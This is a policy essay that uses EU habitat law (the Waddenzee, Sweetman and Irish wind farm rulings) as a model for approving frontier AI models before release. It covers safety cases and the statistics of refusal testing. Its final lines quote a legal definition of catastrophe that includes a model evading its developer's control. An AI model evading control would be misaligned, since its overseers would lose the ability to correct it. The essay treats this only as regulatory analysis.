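# The Habitats Directive's no-adverse-effect test as a model for approving frontier AI

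## The Article 6 procedure and the question of approving AI before release

Article 6 of the European Union's Habitats Directive governs the sites that the EU protects for their habitats and wildlife. Under its third paragraph, a public authority may not permit a project that could affect such a site until it has established that the project will not harm the site. Courts and planning offices have applied this rule for about thirty years.

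Since 2023, governments and AI developers have argued over whether the state should approve the most capable AI models before their release, and on what evidence. Article 6 is a useful comparison because it is a long-tested rule that withholds approval while doubt remains. The comparison is an analogy, since no EU law applies Article 6 to the release of an AI model. A data centre beside a protected marsh may need an assessment under the article, like any other building.

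### What the Directive protects

The Council of the European Communities adopted the Habitats Directive (*Council Directive 92/43/EEC*) in 1992. In the recitals, which precede the articles and give the reasons for them, the Council wrote that natural habitats were continuing to deteriorate and that more and more wild species were under serious threat. Because the threats often crossed borders, it concluded that the member states had to act together.

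The result was Natura 2000, a network of sites that host the habitat types and species listed in the Directive's annexes. It also includes the areas that states classify for birds under the older Birds Directive. The aim is to keep the listed habitats and species at "favourable conservation status" across their natural range, or restore them to it.

The recitals accept that biodiversity sometimes depends on human activity, and these sites are not wildernesses. The state designates each site to protect particular habitats and species, not everything inside the boundary. It should set conservation objectives for those habitats and species, meaning the condition they ought to reach or keep, and authorities judge harm against those objectives. A project does not count as harming the site if it only spoils the view or affects only species for which the site was not designated.

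### One project through the procedure

The European Commission explains its reading of Article 6 in *Managing Natura 2000 sites* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019), a notice that gathers the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The notice is guidance, and only the Court can interpret the Directive authoritatively.

A hypothetical project shows how the steps fit together. A ferry company wants to build a terminal in an estuary, one kilometre outside a Natura 2000 site. The state designated the site for its mudflats and common seals, and the conservation objectives are to keep 900 hectares of mudflat and a breeding colony of 300 seals.

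The state has some duties before the company applies for anything. Article 6(1) requires it to take positive conservation measures, for example through a management plan. Article 6(2) requires it to take "appropriate steps to avoid" the deterioration of habitats and any significant disturbance of the species. This duty always applies, so if tour boats already drive the seals off their sandbanks, the state has to deal with the boats, whether or not they need a permit. It may even have to counter natural changes, such as a rising sea.

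The ferry company's application triggers Article 6(3), which covers any plan or project that is not needed to manage the site and is "likely to have a significant effect" on it. The competent authority (the public body that decides on consent) first carries out screening to decide whether the terminal needs a full study. The threshold for "likely" is low, so the authority must order the study unless it can exclude a significant effect from objective information. Being outside the site's boundary does not exempt the terminal, and neither would being small. What counts as significant depends on the site. In the Commission's example, losing a hundred square metres may matter a great deal to a small site with rare orchids and not at all to a large steppe.

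Two further rules make it hard for a project to avoid full assessment at the screening stage. The authority must ignore the company's promise to drive no piles while the seals are breeding, because the Court has ruled that measures to reduce harm do not count at this stage. The authority must also consider the terminal together with other plans and projects, since small effects add up. These include a marina that has permission but has not been started and a dredging scheme whose owner has applied for consent, but not a hotel that somebody only hopes to build.

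The terminal does not pass screening, so it needs an appropriate assessment, the scientific study of its effects on the site. The Directive prescribes no method, but the Court requires the study to use the best scientific knowledge in the field, identify every aspect of the project that could affect the conservation objectives, and reach complete, precise and definitive findings. For the terminal, the study would need recent seal counts, a forecast of underwater noise and a model of how the breakwater will shift sediment.

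The piling ban can count as mitigation if the company explains in detail how it will work, who will carry it out and when, and what evidence shows that it will protect the seals. Digging new mudflat further up the coast would make up for damage instead of preventing it, so it is compensation and cannot help the terminal pass.

The public has stronger rights under Article 6(3) than its text suggests. The text provides for obtaining the opinion of the general public only "if appropriate", but the Court has read it together with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public rights in environmental decisions, and held that the public concerned has a right to take part. Recognised environmental groups can also challenge the authority's decisions, including its conclusions about risk.

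The authority then applies the no-adverse-effect test. It may consent to the terminal "only after having ascertained that it will not adversely affect" the site's integrity, meaning the lasting preservation of the features for which the state protected it. Suppose the piling ban resolves the doubts about the seals, but one credible sediment model shows the mudflat holding steady and another shows it losing 20 hectares over thirty years. The authority must refuse, because it may consent only where no reasonable scientific doubt remains. Harm to the mudflat alone would be enough for the terminal to fail the test, and the authority cannot consider the jobs the terminal would bring at this stage.

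They may have a place under Article 6(4), the exception. It has three conditions, and the order matters:

1. No alternative solution exists. If an existing harbour thirty kilometres away could take the ferries with less damage to the site, the terminal stops here. Cost may enter the comparison but cannot be the only reason for rejecting an alternative, and the authority must also consider building nothing.
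2. There are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". The company's profits will not do. A year-round link for an island with no other route to a hospital might.
3. The state takes every compensatory measure needed to protect the coherence of the network, and informs the Commission. The new mudflat up the coast could at last count.

The grounds are narrower for sites with habitats or species that the Directive marks as priorities. For these sites, the state may rely only on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless it first obtains the Commission's opinion on some other reason. An authority may still refuse a project that meets all the conditions for the exception.

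If the authority permits the terminal after a faultless assessment and the mudflat later begins to erode, Article 6(2) still applies. The Court has relied on this continuing duty because a lawful permission can turn out to be mistaken.

### Where the burden lies

Article 6(3) limits when the "competent national authorities" may consent. It does not require the proponent, the party seeking consent, to prove anything, and it does not specify who must write the appropriate assessment. Its effect, however, is nearly the same as requiring the proponent to prove its project safe.

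The authority must refuse a project while doubt remains, which puts the burden on the proponent and gives it every reason to supply the evidence that would remove the doubt. The bird charity RSPB's *How do the Habitats Regulations protect our most important wildlife sites?* describes British practice under regulations that derive from the Directive. The applicant gathers the information and normally submits a "shadow" assessment, a draft of the document that the authority is supposed to produce. The authority takes advice from the official nature conservation bodies, carries out the formal assessment and decides. An obvious weakness is that the party with most to gain from approval writes the first version.

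The Commission's notice in the Official Journal of the European Union puts the onus on "demonstrating the absence of adverse effects rather than their presence", and ties this to the precautionary principle. Broadly, that principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The notice places the burden of proof on a particular party only for the exception in Article 6(4), where whoever wants to use the exception must show that its conditions are met.

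An AI law that let developers certify their own models as safe would leave the state free of blame if a certificate proved worthless. Under Article 6(3), by contrast, an authority that consents on the basis of a poor study has itself broken the law, and an environmental group can take it to court. The structure of the article suggests that a regulator under a similar AI rule would need enough expertise of its own to find the flaws in a developer's evidence.

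The EU may yet change the rule. In December 2025 the Commission announced a "stress test" of its nature directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nature protection laws face stress test amid drive for simplification* (2026). The European Committee of the Regions lists the application of Article 6, particularly appropriate assessment, among the stress test's three main topics. The Commission's work programme for 2027 includes a review of both directives, according to ClientEarth's *EU Commission threatens to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition*, a press release from campaigners against any revision.

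The European Parliament voted on 25 November 2026 to loosen the rules after the conservative EPP group abandoned a compromise, according to Johansson (2026), *EU-parlamentet röstade för uppluckring av naturskyddet*. Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, a page with AI-generated text, gives the count as 367 to 268 with 25 abstentions. According to that page, Parliament's adopted position includes a request that the Commission propose revising both directives, and the bill would speed up environmental assessments for "strategic" projects, including data centres. Parliament must still negotiate the bill with the member states' governments.

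### Approving an AI model before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers have found capability hard to define in law, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Many rules therefore use training computation as a proxy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defined frontier AI as models that are trained with the most computation to date and may endanger national security, and noted that 10^26 operations had emerged as a standard threshold. Belfield acknowledged that this approach assumes more computation reliably brings more capability, and that major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for such a scheme.

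Deployment means putting a model to use, for example by opening it to the public, selling access to chosen customers or publishing its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Under pre-deployment approval, a developer must get a public body's consent before deploying a model. Approval of a training run would come months earlier, when there is no finished model to test.

Existing and proposed rules on AI releases don't all involve approval. They fall into four kinds, which differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

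Under disclosure rules, the developer must publish information but decides alone whether to release a model. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law delays a release because of doubt about the model's safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes safety frameworks as the core of an emerging consensus.

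Under some arrangements, a government body or outside evaluator tests a model before release but cannot block it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for giving the federal government early access. The EU's general rules on environmental impact assessment are similar. The Court of Justice has contrasted them with Article 6(3) because they regulate how authorities deliberate but do not bind them to a particular decision.

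**Approval unless the state objects.** The developer notifies the authority, waits for a fixed period and may then release the model if the authority has not objected. None of the American measures just described works this way. Belfield's suggestion that companies notify the government of large training runs would come close if the regulator had a deadline for stopping the runs. The weakness of this procedure is that a project can go ahead without the authority having decided that it is safe. The ferry terminal would have gone ahead under this rule, because the two sediment models conflicted and the authority was overworked.

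A regulator could refuse release unless the developer shows that the model is safe. This is the last of three stages in Belfield's "release gate regulation". Companies first share their own test results, and independent bodies then run tests too. If the tests did not show a model to be acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process by which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed in June was voluntary.

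Article 6(3) requires approval before a project goes ahead, and its standard is strict. A licensing rule can use any standard, and one such as "acceptably safe" lets the regulator decide how much risk to accept. The no-adverse-effect test in Article 6(3) does not give the regulator that choice. A project's overriding benefits count only under the exception in Article 6(4), which has separate conditions.

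Appeals to precaution do not settle which kind of rule AI needs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on whether international law obliges states to regulate AI, notes that under a weaker interpretation, the precautionary principle "does not require but rather justifies" restrictive measures. A government could accept that interpretation and still choose disclosure. The OECD treats precaution as a way to manage how innovations enter use, with the rules revised as experiments and gradual expansion provide lessons. That approach is hard to reconcile with Article 6(3), which requires authorities to know a project's effects before they consent to it. A developer might gather evidence about a model by releasing it gradually, but a strict copy of Article 6(3) would forbid any release until that evidence existed.

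One web search and one preprint search turned up no proposal to use Article 6 itself as a model for approving AI, though searches this brief could have missed one. The closest works were *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues from the precautionary principle in international law, and proposals such as Belfield's, which borrows mainly from nuclear energy regulation.

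## Cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea: who must remove the doubt

Article 6(3) does not specify how sure an authority must be that a project is harmless, or what it should do when scientists disagree. The rule that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain came from a case about cockle fishing in the Netherlands, known as *Waddenzee* after the Dutch name for the Wadden Sea. In *The Use of Scientific Evidence in Precautionary Decision-Making in EU Environmental Law*, Jennings (2022) describes it as the leading case on the Habitats Directive.

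### The licences and the evidence

The Wadden Sea is an area of tidal flats and shallow water beside the North Sea. Its Dutch part is a protected site for birds, and oystercatchers and eider ducks feed there on shellfish, including the cockles that the dredgers wanted. Beukema (2023), in *Well-founded and supposed negative effects of cockle dredging on tidal-flat sediment*, describes how a ship tows a suction dredge up to 115 centimetres wide, which loosens the sand with water jets, ploughs about five centimetres deep and keeps everything more than 1.5 centimetres across. Van Gils, Piersma and colleagues (2006), in *Shellfish Dredging Pushes a Flexible Avian Top Predator*, counted only 11 licence holders with 22 boats, although about three quarters of the Dutch flats were open to them.

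The fishermen needed a new licence every year. The European Court of Human Rights (2009) set out the history when it later dealt with a complaint from their association. In July 1999 the deputy minister responsible for fisheries and nature allowed a catch of up to 10,000 tonnes of cockle meat that autumn, and a year later up to 9,775 tonnes. The Wadden Sea Society, a conservation group, objected both times, for itself and for the Dutch bird protection society. It argued that dredging did lasting damage to the seabed and took food that the birds needed.

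The deputy minister rejected the first objection partly because nobody had established that the damage was irreversible, and the second because nobody had established a real threat to the birds' feeding grounds. In effect, the objectors had to prove harm. Dutch policy for the Wadden Sea was already precautionary on paper, since it gave nature the benefit of the doubt wherever the best information left "obvious doubt" about the absence of significant harm. But most of the studies the authorities consulted did not clearly point to such harm, and the licences were issued.

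Those studies left much unsettled. *The effects of shellfish fishery on the ecosystems* (Ens, Smaal and de Vlas, 2004) reported the results of a large evaluation that the Dutch government had commissioned. It estimated from model calculations that cockle fishing had cut the number of oystercatchers the Wadden Sea could support by about 15,000. The wintering population had fallen from 260,000 to 175,000, but the report attributed most of that fall to the loss of mussel beds. It found no evidence that cockle fishing had harmed eider ducks.

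Even the extent of the dredging depended on which area it was measured against. According to Ens and colleagues, dredges touched on average a quarter of the cockle beds in the open areas each year. Beukema gives 1 to 2% for the tidal flats as a whole. Although only the first figure sounds alarming, the two are compatible, because the beds cover only part of the flats.

The government's main safeguard for the birds was to reserve 60% of their average food requirement for them in years when food was scarce. Ens and colleagues found that officials had calculated the requirement incorrectly. The flats have to hold about 2.5 to 3 times as much food as the birds need to eat, because the birds cannot find and reach all of it.

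### The Court's answers

The societies challenged the licences before the Dutch Council of State, which hears appeals against government decisions. In March 2002 it rejected their arguments about the likelihood of harm, but it accepted that EU law might require more than Dutch law did and referred a set of questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In one of them, it asked how certain an authority must be that an activity such as cockle fishing will have no significant effect before permitting it. It offered three possible standards: there is no obvious doubt that the activity will have no such effect, there is no doubt at all, or the authority can ascertain that it will have none.

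The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02* (2004) gave two standards, one for each stage of the procedure.

At screening, the authority must order an appropriate assessment unless it can exclude a significant effect "on the basis of objective information". An effect is significant if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives. At consent, the authority may approve the project only if it has made certain that the project will not adversely affect the site's integrity. The European Court of Justice held that this requires that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains as to the absence of such effects".

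Under both standards, doubt counts against the project. The proponent must provide a study if there is doubt at screening, and loses the project if there is doubt at consent. The judges reasoned that Article 6(3) incorporates the precautionary principle, and that a less stringent criterion could not protect the sites as effectively. They took the wording about reasonable doubt, by analogy, from an earlier judgment about foods made from genetically modified maize, so the standard comes partly from law on the approval of new products.

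Although the Netherlands had never written Article 6(3) into its own law, the Court held that Dutch judges could check whether the deputy minister had stayed within the article's limits. This let the conservation groups enforce the standard against their own government.

In December 2004 the Council of State applied the ruling. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Council found that dredging appeared likely to have a significant effect, "in the absence of scientific evidence to the contrary", and revoked the licences. The gaps in the evidence, which had counted against the conservation groups in 2002, now counted against the fishermen. A later Dutch ruling, summarised by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2006), followed the same logic. It held that the minister should not have let companies bring Irish mussels and oysters into another protected estuary, because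 nobody had shown that this would have no significant effect.

As far as the human rights court knew in 2009, mechanical cockle fishing had stopped in the Dutch Wadden Sea. The ruling was only one of the causes. According to the news site Expatica, a commission under the politician Wim Meijer had accepted gas extraction there but advised that the cockle industry must stop unless it developed a cleaner method. The government decided to buy the dredgers out, and the journalist Tesch reported that an independent commission put the compensation at 85 million euros.

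### When the evidence of harm is wrong

Researchers have since disputed some of the science against dredging. A 2001 study by the ecologist Theunis Piersma and others found that young cockles settled poorly for about eight years after dredging, and Beukema believes it had a decisive influence on the closure. The study left out the data for 1991, the first year after an exceptionally intensive season. When other researchers reanalysed the full series in 2023, they found no delay in recovery. They also rejected the conclusion of van Gils and colleagues that dredging explained the decline of the red knot, a wading bird. Beukema was a co-author of the 2001 study, and tried without success to have it retracted or his name removed.

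This is a weakness of the consent standard. A flawed study that suggests harm can block a project until someone exposes the flaw, and the only safeguard is that the doubt must be reasonable and scientific. In this case the refusal would probably have stood anyway, because the estimate of 15,000 oystercatchers came from separate model calculations and another study had put the birds' annual mortality 43% higher in fished areas. Despite his criticism, Beukema does not want the fishery back, because he thinks the precautionary principle should always prevail in a nature reserve.

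The same problem would arise with AI. If a badly designed test seemed to show that a model could help build a weapon, a regulator applying the standard would have to refuse approval until someone found the error. The developer would have a strong reason to look for it, and would need enough access to the test to do so.

### Each licence as a new project

The deputy minister had argued that Article 6(3) did not apply. The fishermen had dredged for many years without intensifying their work, so in the government's view only the general duty in Article 6(2) to prevent deterioration applied.

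The European Court of Justice disagreed. The Habitats Directive does not define "project", so the judges borrowed a definition from the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment. That definition covers construction works and "other interventions in the natural surroundings", such as dredging for cockles. Although the fishing went back many years, the authority could still treat each application as a distinct project, because each licence required a fresh decision on whether and where the boats could fish.

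The ecology supports this approach. Cockle stocks vary enormously because severe winters kill cockles and many years produce few young. Researchers cited by Beukema calculated that the fleet took between 0 and 29% of the stock in most years from 1990 to 2002, but all of it in 1990, after two years in which few young cockles had settled. The same amount of fishing could therefore do little harm one year and remove nearly all the cockles the next.

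Under a similar AI rule, approval of one version of a model would not extend to its successor, even if the developer described the new version as a modest update. The earlier version's record would be evidence, perhaps good evidence, but it would not replace a new decision. The variation in the cockle stock suggests that an unchanged model may also need reassessment when its surroundings change, for instance when users can connect it to tools that did not exist when the regulator approved it.

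The analogy is incomplete, however, because the cockle licences expired every year, which forced the authority to look again. An AI approval with no end date would not require this review, and a developer can alter a model in small steps, none of which looks like a new project. If a regulator demanded a full assessment for every small change, its staff would soon be unable to keep up. An AI law would therefore have to set an expiry date or define which changes require a new application, and the cockle judgment is little help with that definition.

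### The test as a decision rule

A regulator who weighs benefits against harms needs three quantities: the benefit of the project (*B*), the loss if the harm occurs (*L*) and the probability that it occurs (*p*). The rule is then:

Approve if *B* > *p* × *L*.

The no-adverse-effect test works differently. Suppose that *M* is the set of explanations of a project's effects that a competent scientist could reasonably hold, given the best available knowledge. The rule can then be written as:

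Approve only if every explanation in *M* predicts no adverse effect.

This notation is an interpretation, since the Court set no numerical threshold, but it captures the main features of the judgment. It omits the benefit, and probability matters only in that *M* excludes any explanation too implausible for a competent scientist to hold.

The no-adverse-effect test can require an authority to refuse a licence that it would grant if it weighed expected harm against benefit. Suppose a season's dredging is worth 10 million euros. Most ecologists expect no lasting harm, but one sound study predicts the permanent loss of feeding grounds that the government values at 60 million euros. The regulator's advisers put the chance that the study is right at 5%. The expected harm is therefore 3 million euros, so weighing favours the licence by 7 million, and would favour it at any probability below one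 in six. Under the no-adverse-effect test, the authority must refuse the licence because the study is sound and nobody has answered it. Even if the catch were worth 100 million euros, the authority would still have to refuse under Article 6(3), and the fishermen could only turn to the exception in Article 6(4).

A government that applied the stricter rule to twenty such licences would give up 200 million euros to avoid, on average, one loss of 60 million. That is hard to defend if the figures are right and money can compensate for the loss.

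The case for the stricter rule is that the figures are often wrong, or that the loss is irreparable. The 5% is an estimate, probably based on information from the proponent, who would also have supplied the value of the catch. Because the test excludes the benefit, the proponent gains nothing at this stage by exaggerating it. The Dutch authorities' precise-looking figure for the birds' food requirement was too low by a factor of at least two.

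For AI, the choice between the rules matters less when the possible harm is extreme. If a release could cause a catastrophe costing trillions, weighing also leads to refusal, even if the probability is very small. The rules lead to different decisions for more moderate harms, such as a rise in successful fraud, and when nobody can give a defensible estimate of the probability, which is common with new models.

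### Safety cases

The safety case is the closest thing in AI policy to the cockle ruling's demand on the proponent. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce them. Belfield proposed that AI developers might submit one before a large training run, covering the capabilities and risks they expect, their information security and their plans for testing. In time, the run might also need the regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. If the regulator could not be assured that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead.

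Proposals of this kind are sometimes called affirmative safety, because the developer must show that the system is safe, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. They reverse the position that the Dutch deputy minister took in 1999. In any licensing rule, who carries the burden of proof is a separate choice from how strict the standard is. A law could put the burden on the developer without adopting the very demanding standard of the cockle judgment, for example by accepting a one in a hundred chance of serious harm.

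Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public and claims that it will not usefully help a novice make a biological weapon. The safety case might divide this claim into three parts: filters catch dangerous requests, the model refuses those that get past the filters, and nobody outside the company can remove either safeguard. Each part needs its own evidence. A regulator applying the consent standard would look for the weakest part and ask whether a competent scientist could still doubt it.

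The regulator would also check for gaps, since an appropriate assessment must be complete. Many developers would struggle to meet an equivalent requirement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

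Much of the evidence in such a case would come from tests. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to obtain dangerous instructions and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the probability of seeing no failures would be at most 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

By the same calculation, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*. The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is safe.

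Whether a bound of 0.1% is reassuring depends on how much people use the model. Over a million similar requests, a failure rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures. To show that the expected number of failures over a million requests is below one, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. In general, they would have to test the model about three times as often as people later use it. If a harm is so serious that even one failure is unacceptable, this kind of testing alone is not enough to approve a mass-market product.

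The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 attempts are 30 ideas, each worded in a hundred ways, and all the wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have only 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

The bound applies only to conditions like those tested. If testers find no failures in English conversations, they still don't know the failure rate in other languages, and testing a model as a chatbot shows little about how it will behave once it can run programs. Attackers make this worse because they search for whatever the testers missed rather than choosing requests at random.

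The Dutch authorities had a similar problem with cockles. They surveyed the stock in May and extrapolated to September, when fishing took place. Beukema reports that the estimates were invariably too high and that the government allowed excessive catches as a result. More samples in May would have made the May figure more precise without correcting the extrapolation.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

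The obvious objection is that nobody can prove the absence of harm, so authorities that must be certain could never approve anything. A dredger can always disturb something that no ecologist thought to measure, and a model can always fail on the next request. Jennings reads the cockle judgment as preventing a project from proceeding whenever there is scientific uncertainty, and notes that further research cannot eliminate that uncertainty because new findings raise new questions.

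The judges required certainty, but they defined it as the absence of *reasonable scientific* doubt, so it is too strong to read the judgment as requiring absolute certainty, a term it does not contain. The Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser, had similarly proposed that an authority must be certain, which requires it to be satisfied that no reasonable doubt exists. A project could always cause harm in some unknown way, but that possibility alone is no reason to refuse it, because the doubt must have some scientific basis.

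People establish negatives of this limited kind all the time, usually by showing that the harm has no way to happen. A cockle dredge reaches about five centimetres into the sand, and adult sand gapers, a type of clam, live deeper than that. A biologist can conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the dredge will not scoop them up, without watching three million passes. Some claims about AI have the same form. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot send emails, and an engineer can check that there is no connection. Such an argument can support a safety case where a count of clean trials would not be enough.

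The answer works less well for broad claims about capable models. To separate reasonable doubts from fanciful ones, a regulator needs a body of accepted science. Marine ecologists had one, even though they disagreed about cockles. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues describe "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus". Without that consensus, a regulator might treat every doubt raised by a qualified person as reasonable and refuse almost every release. Or it might decide for itself which doubts count, which would turn the strict standard into a judgment about acceptable risk. The Court's distinction answers the objection that the test is logically impossible to pass, but it does not make the test practicable in a field where safety tests are still immature.

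Natsouli (2021) makes a related criticism from energy law in *The clash between biodiversity protection and renewable energy development*, arguing that the standard of proof may be unrealistic for novel technologies such as some marine energy devices. She adds that the rules can perversely favour large projects over small ones. A small experimental project with uncertain but probably limited effects fails under Article 6(3) and is not important enough to qualify for the exception in Article 6(4). A large project with uncertain and potentially extensive effects can qualify because more depends on it. An AI rule copied from the Directive could likewise block a university's modest model and allow a national champion's flagship model.

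Natsouli recommends favouring small projects over large ones where the effects are uncertain, then monitoring them continuously and adapting the safeguards. The cockle ruling leaves some room for this approach, because it treats each licence as a separate project. By analogy, a developer could seek approval to give a model to 200 vetted testers for three months, with logging and no access to the weights, and use the results in its next application. The first stage would still have to pass the test, but the developer would have to remove the doubt only about the model's use by those testers during those three months, which is much easier than removing it for use by the general public.

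## The Galway bypass: what counts as harm, and to what

The next leading case concerned a road in the west of Ireland that would permanently destroy 1.47 hectares of limestone pavement in a protected site. Scientists in the cockle case had disagreed about how much harm the dredgers did, but here hardly anyone disputed the physical facts. The parties disagreed about whether so small a loss was an adverse effect on the site's integrity.

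### Half a per cent of the pavement

Limestone pavement is bare rock that water has worn into slabs and deep cracks. The Habitats Directive lists it as a priority habitat type, which means that it is in danger of disappearing and that the EU has a particular responsibility for it. The site at Lough Corrib, a lake near Galway, has 14 listed habitat types, six of which are priority types.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the figures in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 11 April 2013* (2013), usually known as *Sweetman*. The bypass would take 1.47 hectares of limestone pavement from a distinct part of the site that had 85 hectares of it, while the whole site had 270 hectares. The loss was therefore 1.7% of the pavement in that part and about 0.5% of the pavement in the whole site.

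The Irish planning board, An Bord Pleanála, approved the road in November 2008. It accepted that the road would have a "localised severe impact" on the site but concluded that it would not harm the site's integrity. Peter Sweetman, an environmental campaigner, challenged the decision. According to the Galway Advertiser's *Planning board felt city bypass would not affect integrity of SAC*, his barrister compared the approval to letting someone destroy 10% of Ireland's early Church stained glass because the country had a lot of it. Sweetman lost in the High Court, and on appeal the Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. There the Irish government and the European Commission supported Sweetman. The two Galway councils and the British government supported the board.

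The Directive does not define "integrity", so both positions were arguable. If integrity is a property of the whole site, a site that keeps more than 268 hectares of its pavement may well still have it. If it depends on each feature for which the state protected the site, losing part of one may be enough to damage the site's integrity.

The judges took the second view, reasoning from the Directive's aim of favourable conservation status. One condition of that status is that the area a habitat covers is stable or increasing, so a site keeps its integrity only if it permanently retains the characteristics that led the state to designate it. Ireland had designated Lough Corrib partly for its limestone pavement, which nobody can replace. The permanent loss of even part of the pavement was therefore an adverse effect, and the board could not approve the road under Article 6(3), though the exception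 in Article 6(4) was still available.

This reasoning does not depend on the percentage lost. If a loss of 0.5% were acceptable because it was small, the next road could take another 0.5% of the original area, and about 180 such roads would use up the pavement. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Habitats* (2012), a post about the Advocate General's opinion in the case, has the phrase "death by a thousand cuts" in its headline.

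The Court's formal answer is limited to priority habitats, and its reasoning relies on the loss being lasting and irreparable. The Court did not hold that every temporary disturbance of a protected site is an adverse effect.

Even so, some lawyers thought the ruling went too far. McIntyre (2013), in *The Appropriate Assessment Process and the Concept of Ecological 'Integrity'*, called it "a judicially creative policy decision" that ignored established scientific thinking about ecosystems. The Commission's guidance had included a checklist for site integrity, with questions about the balance between key species, habitat fragmentation and how the site functions. An ecologist using it might have concluded that Lough Corrib could lose 1.47 hectares of rock and function as before. McIntyre warned that such a strict standard might lead governments to use the exception more readily, or to weaken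 the law.

McIntyre's criticism is persuasive as ecology, but the Court's version has the advantage that officials can apply it. Anyone with a map can see whether a road covers the pavement, while experts hired by opposite sides can disagree for years about whether an ecosystem still functions.

### The new road and the old boundary

The bypass plans were shelved in 2013 after the ruling, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ring road for Galway city gets green light*. The councils later proposed a different route, 18 kilometres long instead of 21. The planning board, by then renamed An Coimisiún Pleanála, approved it in March 2026.

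The reasons appear in Coimisiún Pleanála's *Direction CD-021983-26* (2026). The commission carried out an appropriate assessment for 22 protected sites, including Lough Corrib, and found that the road would not adversely affect the integrity of any of them. The same document records that the road will destroy limestone pavement, active blanket bog and a petrifying spring, all priority habitats, and that no condition could avoid or mitigate the loss. Most of the pavement will be lost to the footings of a viaduct. The affected areas of habitat lie outside the protected sites, so the no-adverse-effect test did not protect them.

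The rock is the same type on both sides of the site boundary, but the state has undertaken to preserve it only on the inside. Article 6(3) can be so strict because it applies to a limited area and a list of features, and because the authority knows what condition those features should be in. Without those limits, a rule against losing any limestone pavement would have stopped the second road as well as the first.

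### When the state has set no objectives

In *Sweetman* the Court also held that an appropriate assessment must contain complete, precise and definitive findings and "cannot have lacunae", or gaps, and that national courts are responsible for checking this. But nobody can tell whether a study is complete without knowing what it was supposed to cover. The Court faced this problem in 2026, in two cases about Irish wind farms.

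In 2022 the planning board let a company put up taller turbines at a wind farm in County Waterford, 13 kilometres from the Blackwater Callows, a protected area for whooper swans and other waterbirds. In 2023 it approved another wind farm, 9.9 kilometres from the same area. Ireland did not adopt conservation objectives specific to the Blackwater Callows until March 2024. In the first case, nobody disputed that surveys had found no whooper swans on or near the wind farm. The Irish High Court concluded that the taller turbines would not harm the protected area, whatever its objectives turned out to be.

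Advocate General Kokott (2026) reasoned in her opinion of 16 April that a project can have an effect only if there is something for it to affect. The conservation objectives define what that is, so both the screening and the full assessment have to refer to them. She nevertheless advised the Court that an authority could go ahead without formally adopted objectives. In that case, she said, the authority should assume that the objectives cover every listed habitat and species present at the site, except for insignificant occurrences, and that in some cases they also cover the site's potential to recover.

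Kokott expected this assumption to increase a site's protection. The official data form for the Blackwater Callows lists ten bird species from the Birds Directive's main list, but the objectives that Ireland eventually adopted include only five. Until then, a developer would have had to show that its project was harmless to all ten. She also warned about the consequences if the Court disagreed. At the hearing, the planning authority had said that the Commission's doubts about the objectives for five sites in Dublin Bay could block every project in the city that discharged waste water into the bay, even after treatment.

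The Court disagreed, and held in its judgment of 16 July 2026, summarised in the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), that an authority cannot validly carry out an appropriate assessment of a site that has no objectives of its own. Without them, the assessment starts from a basis that is neither precise nor complete enough, which increases the risk of approving a harmful project. At screening, an authority may still rule out sites that are too far away or that the project has no plausible way of affecting. But even at that stage, it needs the objectives for any site within the area that the project is likely to affect.

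The Court also refused to limit the ruling to future cases. The law firm William Fry's briefing, *European Court Issues Key Ruling on AA and AA Screening*, reports that the Court found Ireland had not shown a risk of serious difficulties, since it had adopted objectives for all its bird areas in 2024. Another firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *No Objectives, No Assessment*, advises that valid permissions should be safe if nobody challenged them within the eight weeks allowed by Irish law.

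The rule is hard on developers, who can lose a permission because the state neglected its duty, even when the evidence supports them. One argument for it is that anyone who works out a site's objectives during an application already knows which ones the project could meet.

### Two American definitions of catastrophe

The closest AI law comes to a protected object is the definition of catastrophic risk in California's S.B. 53, which the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, largely repeats. Both definitions cover death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model helps someone make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

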